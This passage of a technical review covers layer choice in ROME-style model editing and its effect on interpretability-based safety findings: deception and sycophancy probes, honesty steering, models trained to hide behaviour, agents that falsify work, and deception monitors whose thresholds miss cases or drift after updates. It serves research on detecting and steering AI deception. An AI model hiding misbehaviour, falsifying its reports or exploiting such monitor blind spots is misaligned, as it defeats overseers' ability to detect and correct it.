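If tracing can't pick a layer for each fact, an editor can use the same layer for all of them, but some edits may work less well. Datta and colleagues used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to edit facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. For each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, they compared each fact's own best layer with the "golden layer", the single layer that did best on average. They measured rewrite accuracy, the share of tokens in the new answer that the model predicts correctly given the correct preceding tokens.

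The difference was not statistically significant in 5 of the 15 cases. The size of the gap is more informative than its significance, because a fact's own best layer can never do worse than the fixed one, and a large enough dataset would make even a trivial gap significant. On ZSRE, WikiRecent and CounterFact, the gap was at most 0.024 in every model.

The exception was WikiBio, where the new answer is a long statement instead of a name. The fixed layer scored 0.826 against 0.890 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.854 against 0.930 in Gemma. As with steering layers picked in hindsight, these gaps are upper limits on what a practical method could gain.

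Datta and colleagues picked both kinds of layer on the test data, but they also tried picking the fixed layer on a proxy set, a separate tenth of each dataset. This usually lowered the score by less than 0.02. The largest drop was on ZSRE in Gemma, from 0.976 with layer 18, picked on the test data, to 0.933 with layer 27, picked on the proxy set. Using a proxy set from a different dataset also worked, with an average drop of 0.018, but WikiBio was again an exception. For LLaMA2, the layer picked on CounterFact scored only 0.840 on WikiBio, compared with 0.984 for the layer picked on WikiBio's own proxy set.

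"Golden layer" suggests a single best place, but the best layer depends on the score. These are the best layers on ZSRE, counting from 0:

| Score | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | LLaMA2-7B (32) | Gemma3-12B (48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Rewording | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Unrelated facts | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Consequences | 29 | 12 | 22 |
| Average of the four | 16 | 7 | 19 |

Edits to layer 47, the last layer of GPT-2 XL, probably leave unrelated facts intact because they do almost nothing. Editing at any layer failed to make the model reliably draw conclusions from its new fact. The best scores were 0.48, 0.60 and 0.55, so choosing a better layer won't solve this problem.

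### Layer Gradient Analysis

To avoid editing at every layer, Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which makes no edits at all. It works on a proxy set as follows:

1. For each fact $i$, compute the model's loss on the question with the old answer, and the gradient $g_{i,\ell}$ of that loss with respect to the feed-forward weights of each layer $\ell$.
2. Do the same with the new answer to get $g'_{i,\ell}$.
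3. Score each layer by the sum of the dot products,
$$\phi_\ell = \sum_i g_{i,\ell}^\top\, g'_{i,\ell}.$$
4. Discard layers whose scores are outliers. By default, this means scores that lie more than one interquartile range outside the middle half.
5. Edit every fact at the remaining layer with the highest score.

Their justification is that a high score guarantees a small edit. For a single fact, the smallest weight change that lowers the new answer's loss by $\delta$ has length about $\delta/\|g'_\ell\|$. Since $\phi_\ell \le \|g_\ell\|\,\|g'_\ell\|$, this length is at most $\delta G/\phi_\ell$, where $G$ is the largest $\|g_\ell\|$ across layers.

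But this argument doesn't explain why the old answer should matter. If the goal is the smallest change, ranking layers by $\|g'_\ell\|$ alone is enough, and the bound in terms of $\phi_\ell$ is looser. A positive dot product also means that a small step towards the new answer makes the old answer more likely, which is an odd thing to want when the edit is meant to replace the old answer.

The experiments give some support for using both gradients. On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, the full method scored 0.733 overall, compared with 0.494 for the new answer's gradient alone. The two versions scored the same in LLaMA2 and Gemma.

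### Accuracy and cost compared with tracing

The next table compares ways of choosing a layer for ZSRE. Each value is the plain average of four scores: the new answer, rewording, unrelated facts and consequences. (For GPT-2 XL, the overall scores printed in the comparison with random layers don't match this average, so the first three values in that column are recalculated.)

| Selection method | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
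|---|---|---|---|
| Three random layers, averaged | 0.724 | 0.831 | 0.709 |
| Causal tracing | 0.789 | 0.855 | 0.751 |
| LGA | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.782 |
| Trial edits at every layer, on the proxy set | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.826 |

Layers chosen by tracing beat random layers in all three models. Averaged over many facts, tracing seems to point to a usable region, though it can't choose a layer for a particular fact. LGA beat tracing by 0.007 to 0.031, and trial edits beat LGA by 0.002 to 0.045. On WikiRecent, LGA and tracing were within 0.004 of each other in every model, and an older gradient method, SaLEM, beat both for GPT-2 XL.

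An average can also hide a large loss on one measure. In Gemma, using LGA's layer instead of the one tracing chose raised the score for the new answer from 0.858 to 0.954, but lowered the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same from 0.942 to 0.774. Many editors would prefer tracing's layer. CounterFact's overall score uses the harmonic mean, which drops more than an ordinary average when one score is much lower than the others. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J scored 100 for the new answer, 96.6 for rewording and 10.3 for neighbours, which gives an ordinary average of 69 but a harmonic mean of 25.5.

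LGA's main advantage is speed. In GPT-2 XL, it was roughly 30 to 60 times as fast as running trial edits at every layer, because it needs only two gradients per fact to cover the whole model. Tracing saved much less time, and on WikiBio's long texts it sometimes took about as long as trial edits. Similarly, Hase and colleagues' tracing runs took about 12 hours on one GPU for the 652 facts, while editing the same facts at eight layers with one method took about eight hours. Since trial edits measure what the person editing the model cares about, there is little reason to use tracing instead.

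### Damage from repeated edits

Each ROME edit slightly disturbs other facts, and the disturbances add up. Suppose every new edit affects an earlier fact at 5% of the edit's full strength. After ten edits, the total disturbance is 50% of a full edit if they all push in the same direction, and about 16% if the directions are random. After 1,000 edits in random directions, it is about 158%. A layer where keys overlap less should therefore hold more edits. To compare layers, an editor could average the size of $s(k)$ over pairs of facts at each layer, although this shortcut needs testing.

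The gap between layers can grow quickly as edits accumulate. Datta and colleagues used R-ROME to apply ten ZSRE edits in a row to each model. The table shows rewrite accuracy after single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model, and after all ten edits in a row.

| Model | Layer chosen by | Single edits | After ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 0.967 | 0.508 |
| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 0.985 | 0.827 |
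| LLaMA2-7B | Tracing | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| LLaMA2-7B | LGA | 0.963 | 0.969 |
| Gemma3-12B | Tracing | 0.858 | 0.650 |
| Gemma3-12B | LGA | 0.954 | 0.489 |

In GPT-2 XL, two layers whose scores differed by 0.02 on single edits differed by 0.32 after ten edits. In Gemma, the layer that scored better on single edits scored worse after ten. That layer had already changed more unrelated answers on single edits, so poor results on unrelated facts may be an early warning that a layer will handle repeated edits badly. With SaLEM's layer in GPT-2 XL, only 2.5% of unrelated answers stayed the same after ten edits.

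Ten facts are too few to rank layers reliably, and the paper's summary figures can mislead. It reports that LGA's layers beat SaLEM's by 511% on average after ten edits, but most of that average comes from one comparison in which SaLEM scored 0.012. Still, the results show that a layer can look nearly perfect for single edits and fail within ten edits.

Spreading each edit over several layers may help when a model needs many edits. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had an overall score of 85.8 and ROME 50.3, and ROME's performance had begun to deteriorate by 32 edits. But MEMIT wrote all 10,000 facts together, while ROME wrote them one by one. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a fairer comparison, in which both methods edited one fact at a time. MEMIT forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but the model's recall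 of neighbouring facts still deteriorated steadily under both methods. MEMIT's advantage could come from editing several layers or from fitting new facts less strictly than ROME does.

### Choosing a layer in practice

Many editors make no search and take the layer from a toolkit. In *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, the researchers used ROME to edit moral judgements at the default layer in a toolkit called EasyEdit, without tracing. A default is reasonable for a well-studied model and short facts about named subjects. It is riskier for a new model, or for edits like these, where the key comes from a phrase describing an action. In those cases a small search is worth the effort:

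1. **Collect a proxy set** of about 100 facts that resemble the planned edits, including the length of the answers.
2. **Make trial edits** in a coarse-to-fine sweep, restoring the original weights after each one. At the roughly four seconds per edit that Meng and colleagues report for ROME on GPT-J, the 1,400 edits needed for a 32-layer model would take about an hour and a half. If edits are much slower, use LGA to make a shortlist, add a few middle layers, and make trial edits only there.
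3. **Check rewording, neighbouring facts and consequences** as well as the new answer. Set a minimum for neighbouring facts before looking at the results, so that a high average can't hide damage.
4. **Repeat the edits in series** at the best two or three layers, with as many edits as the real job needs. Test the earliest edits again at the end, along with facts that should not have changed.
5. **Fix the layer** and run all the checks once on a separate test set.

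The fourth step is unnecessary for a single edit, and any layer on the plateau will probably work. For hundreds of edits, that step should matter most in choosing the layer, and the comparison should include MEMIT over a range of layers.

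## How far safety findings depend on the layer

Many claims about language model safety come from a probe or a steering vector at one layer. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know how the researchers chose the layer, whether they published results for other layers, and whether the conclusion would hold a few layers away. These questions matter much more for some kinds of claims than for others.

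### Existence, size and absence

Let $E(\ell)$ be the effect that a test measures at layer $\ell$, such as how much steering changes a behaviour or how far a probe's AUROC rises above 0.5.

| Claim | Meaning | What a result at one layer can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a property | $E(\ell) > 0$ at some layer | Enough to establish the claim |
| The effect has a certain size | $E(\ell)$ has that value at a stated layer, or at the best one | The size at that layer |
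| The model lacks the property | $E(\ell) = 0$ at every layer | Very little |

Finding an effect at one layer is enough to show that the effect exists, provided that the result repeats on new data and random directions don't produce it. Choosing that layer by searching over many biases the measured effect upward, but measuring it again on data not used in the search removes this bias.

A null result at one layer is the weakest evidence of all. Suppose steering works only in a band of five neighbouring layers of a 32-layer model, and a test inside the band detects the effect 80% of the time. Someone who tests one random layer will find nothing with probability

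$$1 - \tfrac{5}{32} \times 0.8 = 0.875,$$

even though the effect exists. If they began by thinking the effect as likely as not, this null result should lower their estimate only from 50% to 47%. Testing every fourth layer always puts at least one test inside the band. Finding nothing at any of those eight layers would lower the estimate to 17% or less. (This ignores false positives.) A middle layer is a better bet than a random one, but only if the band is where it usually is.

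### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio applied the same procedure to deception, sycophancy and high-stakes awareness in Llama-3.1-8B. High-stakes awareness means recognising that a situation, such as a request to assess whether a dam might fail, could have serious consequences. They trained five probes for each behaviour. Two used the mean difference and two used logistic regression, with one of each pair applied at the last token and the other averaged over tokens. The fifth learned how much weight to give each token.

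They chose the detection layer by cross-validated AUROC, using the token-averaged mean difference at all 32 layers. To choose where to steer, they used a normalised indirect effect. The model reads a transcript that doesn't show the behaviour and answers "YES" or "NO" to the question of whether it does. If $D$ is the average probability of "YES" minus that of "NO", then

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}},$$

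where "on" and "off" are unsteered transcripts with and without the behaviour. If $D$ is −0.6 for transcripts without the behaviour and 0.2 for those with it, steering that raises the first figure to −0.2 has an effect of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. They measured this with one layer steered at a time, then chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total.

| | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
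|---|---|---|---|
| Detection layer | 12 | 20 | 19 |
| Cross-validated AUROC there | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.940 |
| Steering layers | 11–15 | 6–10 | 6–10 |
| Unfamiliar test data | Role-play | Real conversations | Arithmetic |
| Best probe's AUROC on it | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.879 |
| Positives that probe caught at 1% false alarms | 7.8% | 5.1% | 20.0% |

Bajwa and Poesio published the curves for all 32 layers. On the selection data, the choice of layer mattered very little for deception, since AUROC barely changed from layer 11 to layer 20. They tested the probes on unfamiliar data only at the chosen layers, so the 0.706 for role-play applies only to layer 12, and layer 17 might have done better or worse.

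Results also depended on how much the test data differed from the training data. On a second deception set, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. That set resembles the training data because each pair contains the same reply, and only the described situation makes it honest or deceptive. In the role-play set, the replies differ.

Bajwa and Poesio's probe for high stakes, which learns token weights, had an AUROC of 0.755 on real conversations. A similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached about 0.96 in a 2025 study by McKenzie and colleagues. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains this gap of about 0.2. But they also cite a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which the same probe scored only about 0.03 lower on an 8-billion-parameter model (0.887) than on a 70-billion-parameter one (0.916). The layer is another possible explanation, since McKenzie's probe read layer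 31 of 80, a relative depth of 0.39, and Bajwa and Poesio's read at a relative depth of 0.63. The two studies also differed in which tokens the probes could use.

### The reversal for sycophancy

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour best on unfamiliar data, and the mean difference steered best as measured by the indirect effect. For sycophancy, the best detector was instead the mean difference at the last token, and the best steering direction came from the probe with learned token weights.

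Bajwa and Poesio attribute part of the reversal to their data, in which the sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. They also never steered with the last-token mean difference, the direction that had performed best at detection.

The choice of layer may have contributed to the reversal. The researchers chose both the detection layer and the steering layers using the token-averaged mean difference, and acknowledge that this slightly favours the mean difference in later comparisons. For sycophancy, the token-averaged probes were the two worst detectors, so layer 19 is the best layer for a method poorly suited to the task. The last-token probe may have performed best at a different layer. Testing every layer with each method would show whether the reversal remains when each uses its own best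 layer.

The choice of steering layers also depends on the measure. Steering with the mean difference at a strength of 1 raised the judge's rating of sycophancy in written replies to arithmetic questions from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. But the indirect effect was −0.92, so the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. A search based on written replies could therefore have picked other layers. The judge's coherence score at that strength was only 4.2 out of 10, perhaps because the steering was applied at full strength at each of the five layers.

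Other studies of the same model disagree about where to steer sycophancy. Layer 16 worked best in Raj's multiple-choice test, while *Sweep Less, Steer More* found layer 20 best, although the best layers for its other behaviours fell between 11 and 18. At the layers that $d'$ ranked highest for sycophancy, steering lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, so someone who tested only those layers would have concluded that steering backfires. All three studies support the claim that steering can change sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, but not the claim that sycophancy has a particular layer.

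### Deception probes

The deception probes in Llama-3.1-8B used paired honest and deceptive instructions, a design from a 2025 study of strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B. In that study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose layer 22 of 80 by comparing trained probes. Bajwa and Poesio report that the resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-play set.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* measured how much the choice of layer affects probes of this kind. The layer explained 2.7% of the variation in AUROC among its Gemma-2-9B probes and 5.8% in a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with about 71% for the instructions used in training. The study then used layer 20 of Gemma for everything else.

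The 2.7% comes from comparing only three of Gemma's 42 layers (20, 25 and 31). The relative depth that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used would correspond to layer 11 or 12, well outside that range. A factor's share of the variation also depends on how different its options are, so adding layer 2 would probably have raised the share due to layer choice. The result supports only the conclusion that the choice among a few plausible layers matters much less than the training instructions.

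### Persona vectors and inherited layers

Some papers reuse layers chosen in earlier work. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of persona vectors found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. For each trait, it used the layer with the strongest steering effect, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reused the study's layers for the same two models and steered a smaller Llama model, which Chen and colleagues had not tested, at layer 16.

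*PERSONA* (2026) supports the inherited layer for Qwen2.5-7B. It steered ten personality traits at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and layer 20 was best on average and for eight of the ten traits. But it did not adjust the steering coefficient for each layer.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the range of layers from Chen and colleagues' findings to a different model, OLMo-3-7B. They extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints, always at layer 16 or 20. Vectors from a checkpoint 0.22% of the way through pretraining already steered the finished chat model.

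A poor choice of layer can't easily undermine this claim, because a better layer might reveal a persona vector at an even earlier checkpoint but wouldn't make the existing one disappear. The same study found that a vector for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. This is closer to a claim of absence, and testing one layer with one fixed coefficient is weak evidence for it. Sweeping the layers at an early and a late checkpoint would show whether the best layer changes during training.

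Persona steering generally follows the same pattern as steering for other tasks. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, the effect of steering peaked in a narrow band of central layers and was essentially absent in late ones. Refusal mostly behaves the same way.

### Honesty steering in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* includes a full layer sweep on Llama-3.3-70B. A system prompt told the model to conceal a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user then asked about it. The researchers steered towards honesty at each layer and kept the setting that scored highest on honesty while retaining at least 90% of normal coherence.

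Steering for honesty worked best around layer 26 of 80, and steering for compassion worked best at layer 29. How much the result changed at nearby layers depended on the method. Adding the same vector to every token worked only within a narrow range. For compassion, high strengths made the text incoherent beyond layer 30, just past the best layer. Two selective methods, which steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest or dismissive side of a boundary, worked over a wider range of layers and strengths.

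The researchers fixed the honesty direction before testing it in new settings, so those results are stronger evidence than the sweep itself. On MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with one selective method and to 75.5% with the other. The first method reduced dishonest answers by about 60%, compared with only 15% for steering in earlier work that the study cites. The researchers credit better training examples and a better layer, but they also changed the steering method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the layer contributed.

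Four of the studies discussed here chose layers in Llama-3.3-70B: 22 for deception probes, 26 for honesty steering, 31 for high-stakes probes and 33 for a study of resistance to steering. Although the studies used different tasks and criteria, all four layers fall between 28% and 41% of the model's depth, so this range is a sensible place to start in that model. It doesn't apply to every large model, since honesty steering in the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B worked best near layer 32, halfway through.

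### Resistance to steering

Comparing the size of an effect between models is harder than measuring it in one, because the choice of layer must not favor either model. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered five models off topic while they explained everyday tasks. Sometimes a model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while still being steered. The table shows how often this happened.

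| Model | Layer steered | Relative depth | Layers after it | Successful restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 0.41 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 | 0.48 | 24 | under 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 0.59 | 13 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 0.62 | 10 | under 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 0.62 | 16 | under 1% |

The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, which exist for only some layers. For Gemma-2-27B, the researchers ran everything at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more of the effect. For Llama-3.3-70B, they steered at layer 33, although the autoencoder came from layer 50. They acknowledge the possible bias, but they chose layer 33 before running the main experiments on which features cause the restarts.

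Steering does cause restarts. None of the 7,892 replies generated without steering contained one. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles, without an autoencoder, produced successful restarts in 3.6% of replies.

The comparison between models is much less secure. The researchers suggest that earlier steering leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. If so, the largest model had a large advantage, because it had 47 layers left after the steered layer, while the others had 10 to 24. The choice of layer 22 for Gemma-2-27B has the opposite effect, since it gave that model its better chance. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training, but steering depth is another confound. The Wikipedia directions make a fairer test possible, because a researcher can compute them at any layer. Steering Llama-3.1-8B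 at layer 13 would match the relative depth used for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Introspection

The gap between what a probe can detect and what a model can report can also depend on the layer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector, four times as long as a typical activation, to the activations of one of them. They tested whether the model could name the altered sentence and whether a linear probe could identify it from the last token of the prompt at layer 24. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

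| Layer where they added the vector | Probe | Model's own answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 9.5 points |
| 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% | 45.4 points |

A study that used only layer 6 could have concluded that the model has much more information than it can report. With layer 0, that difference almost disappears. Rubin and colleagues warn against treating a low score at one layer as a general inability. Tests at the two layers may also measure somewhat different things, because a vector added at layer 0 passes through nearly the whole model, and later layers may process the altered sentence as strange text.

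They say they chose layer 0, this strength and the layer-24 probe after a wider sweep. The first two were the settings at which the finished model answered best, which matters for their claim about training. After 8.4 billion tokens of training text, the probe already scored 98.3% while the model's answers were still at chance, at 11.1%. Settings chosen to suit the finished model could have hidden some ability in the early one. In a supporting analysis, they chose the settings for the probe and the answer separately on two batches of data and scored them on a third, which is a better basis for this comparison.

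Part of the probe's 99.1% score also comes from information that any network with this architecture would carry forward, even without training. At the start of training, when the weights were still random, a probe at the same layer scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% after shuffling the labels.

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong layer, but it can also fail at a layer where the information is present. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the layer was adequate, but the standard deception probe used the wrong direction. Its AUROC was 0.374 on one part of MASK, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with different instructions, about lying under pressure, reached 0.697 at the same layer. Probes trained directly on each test set had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, though they may have relied on quirks of those sets.

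*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a probe failure that depends on both the layer and the training data. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest replies could learn either. When the model lies and there are only two possible answers, they are opposite, so a probe that learned the model's output gets every case backwards. The study's probes read the true answer correctly at middle layers and reversed it only at later ones. Someone who looked only at a late layer might conclude that the model no longer represented the true answer. The paper recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive contexts where labelled examples exist.

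Steering raises the same difficulty. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, so they steer against evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model still behaves well, it may be safe, but the vector may also have done nothing at that layer, or only removed the words "this looks like a test" from the replies. The developer should first show that steering changes something else that depends on the suspicion, then repeat the test at several layers and strengths.

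*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) shows why it is worth trying another kind of intervention when steering has only a weak effect at several layers. It tested whether steering Qwen2.5-7B towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinating personas would make it try to persuade people unprompted. After steering at layers 15, 20 and 25 separately, the researchers steered all layers together, but this only slightly increased persuasion for most personas on two kinds of topic. Fine-tuning the model on examples of evil replies changed its behaviour dramatically on every kind of topic, so the weak steering results didn't show that the model couldn't be made to behave this way.

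Tests on models with known problems can show how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. AuditBench contains models trained to hide a particular behaviour and deny it. An investigator using the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool found the hidden behaviour about 40% of the time. Using the vector from the honesty study on the same models raised the rate to 80–90%.

Anyone claiming that a model lacks a property should run a check like this at the layers and steering strengths used for the claim, and report the largest effect the data can't rule out. For example, if none of 100 steered replies shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be about 3%.

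### Monitors and model updates

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a layer, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at the threshold the monitor uses. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe at layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash that was meant to detect when an AI agent had falsified something. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

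Even a 2% false-alarm rate may be too high for an agent that takes many turns. If errors are independent, a harmless run of 20 turns has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.98^{20}$). Developers should therefore compare layers on unfamiliar data, by the share of bad cases caught at the false-alarm rate they can accept. The high-stakes probe with learned token weights caught 94.4% of cases at 1% false alarms on familiar data, but only 7.3% on real conversations.

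After a developer updates a model, the old direction may still steer it. In the honesty study, a vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B also corrected versions that later fine-tuning had made dishonest. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their earliest persona vectors could steer the finished model, even though their cosine similarity with the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

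A monitor is more sensitive to such changes. Suppose a probe separates two classes by four standard deviations, and the best direction then turns until its cosine with the old one is 0.3. If the noise is equal in all directions, the old probe now separates the classes by only 1.2 standard deviations. Its AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.80, and the share of positives it catches at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 95% to 13%. Most updates will change a model far less than pretraining does, but even a small shift in scores can make the threshold inaccurate. If scores on ordinary text rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for 2% false alarms will produce 6%. AUROC won't show this if the scores of both classes rise by the same amount.

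After an update, a developer can check the layer and the threshold in five steps:

1. Run a saved set of labelled conversations through the new model and record the activations at every layer. If the labels concern the model's own conduct, collect and label new replies too.
2. Score the old probe at its old layer without retraining it.
3. Retrain the probe at every layer. If retraining restores performance at the old layer, the direction has changed. If it works only at other layers, the monitor has to move.
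4. Reset the threshold using ordinary traffic from the new model.
5. Test the final probe once on a kind of data that played no part in the earlier steps.

A model with a different number of layers or a different architecture needs a new probe from the start.

Another option is to probe a separate model that doesn't change. *AgentDecept* replayed Gemini's agent runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. Updating the agent then leaves the probe's layer and direction valid, although the new agent's text may still require a new threshold. But the second model receives only the transcript, so the probe can't detect an intention that leaves no trace there.
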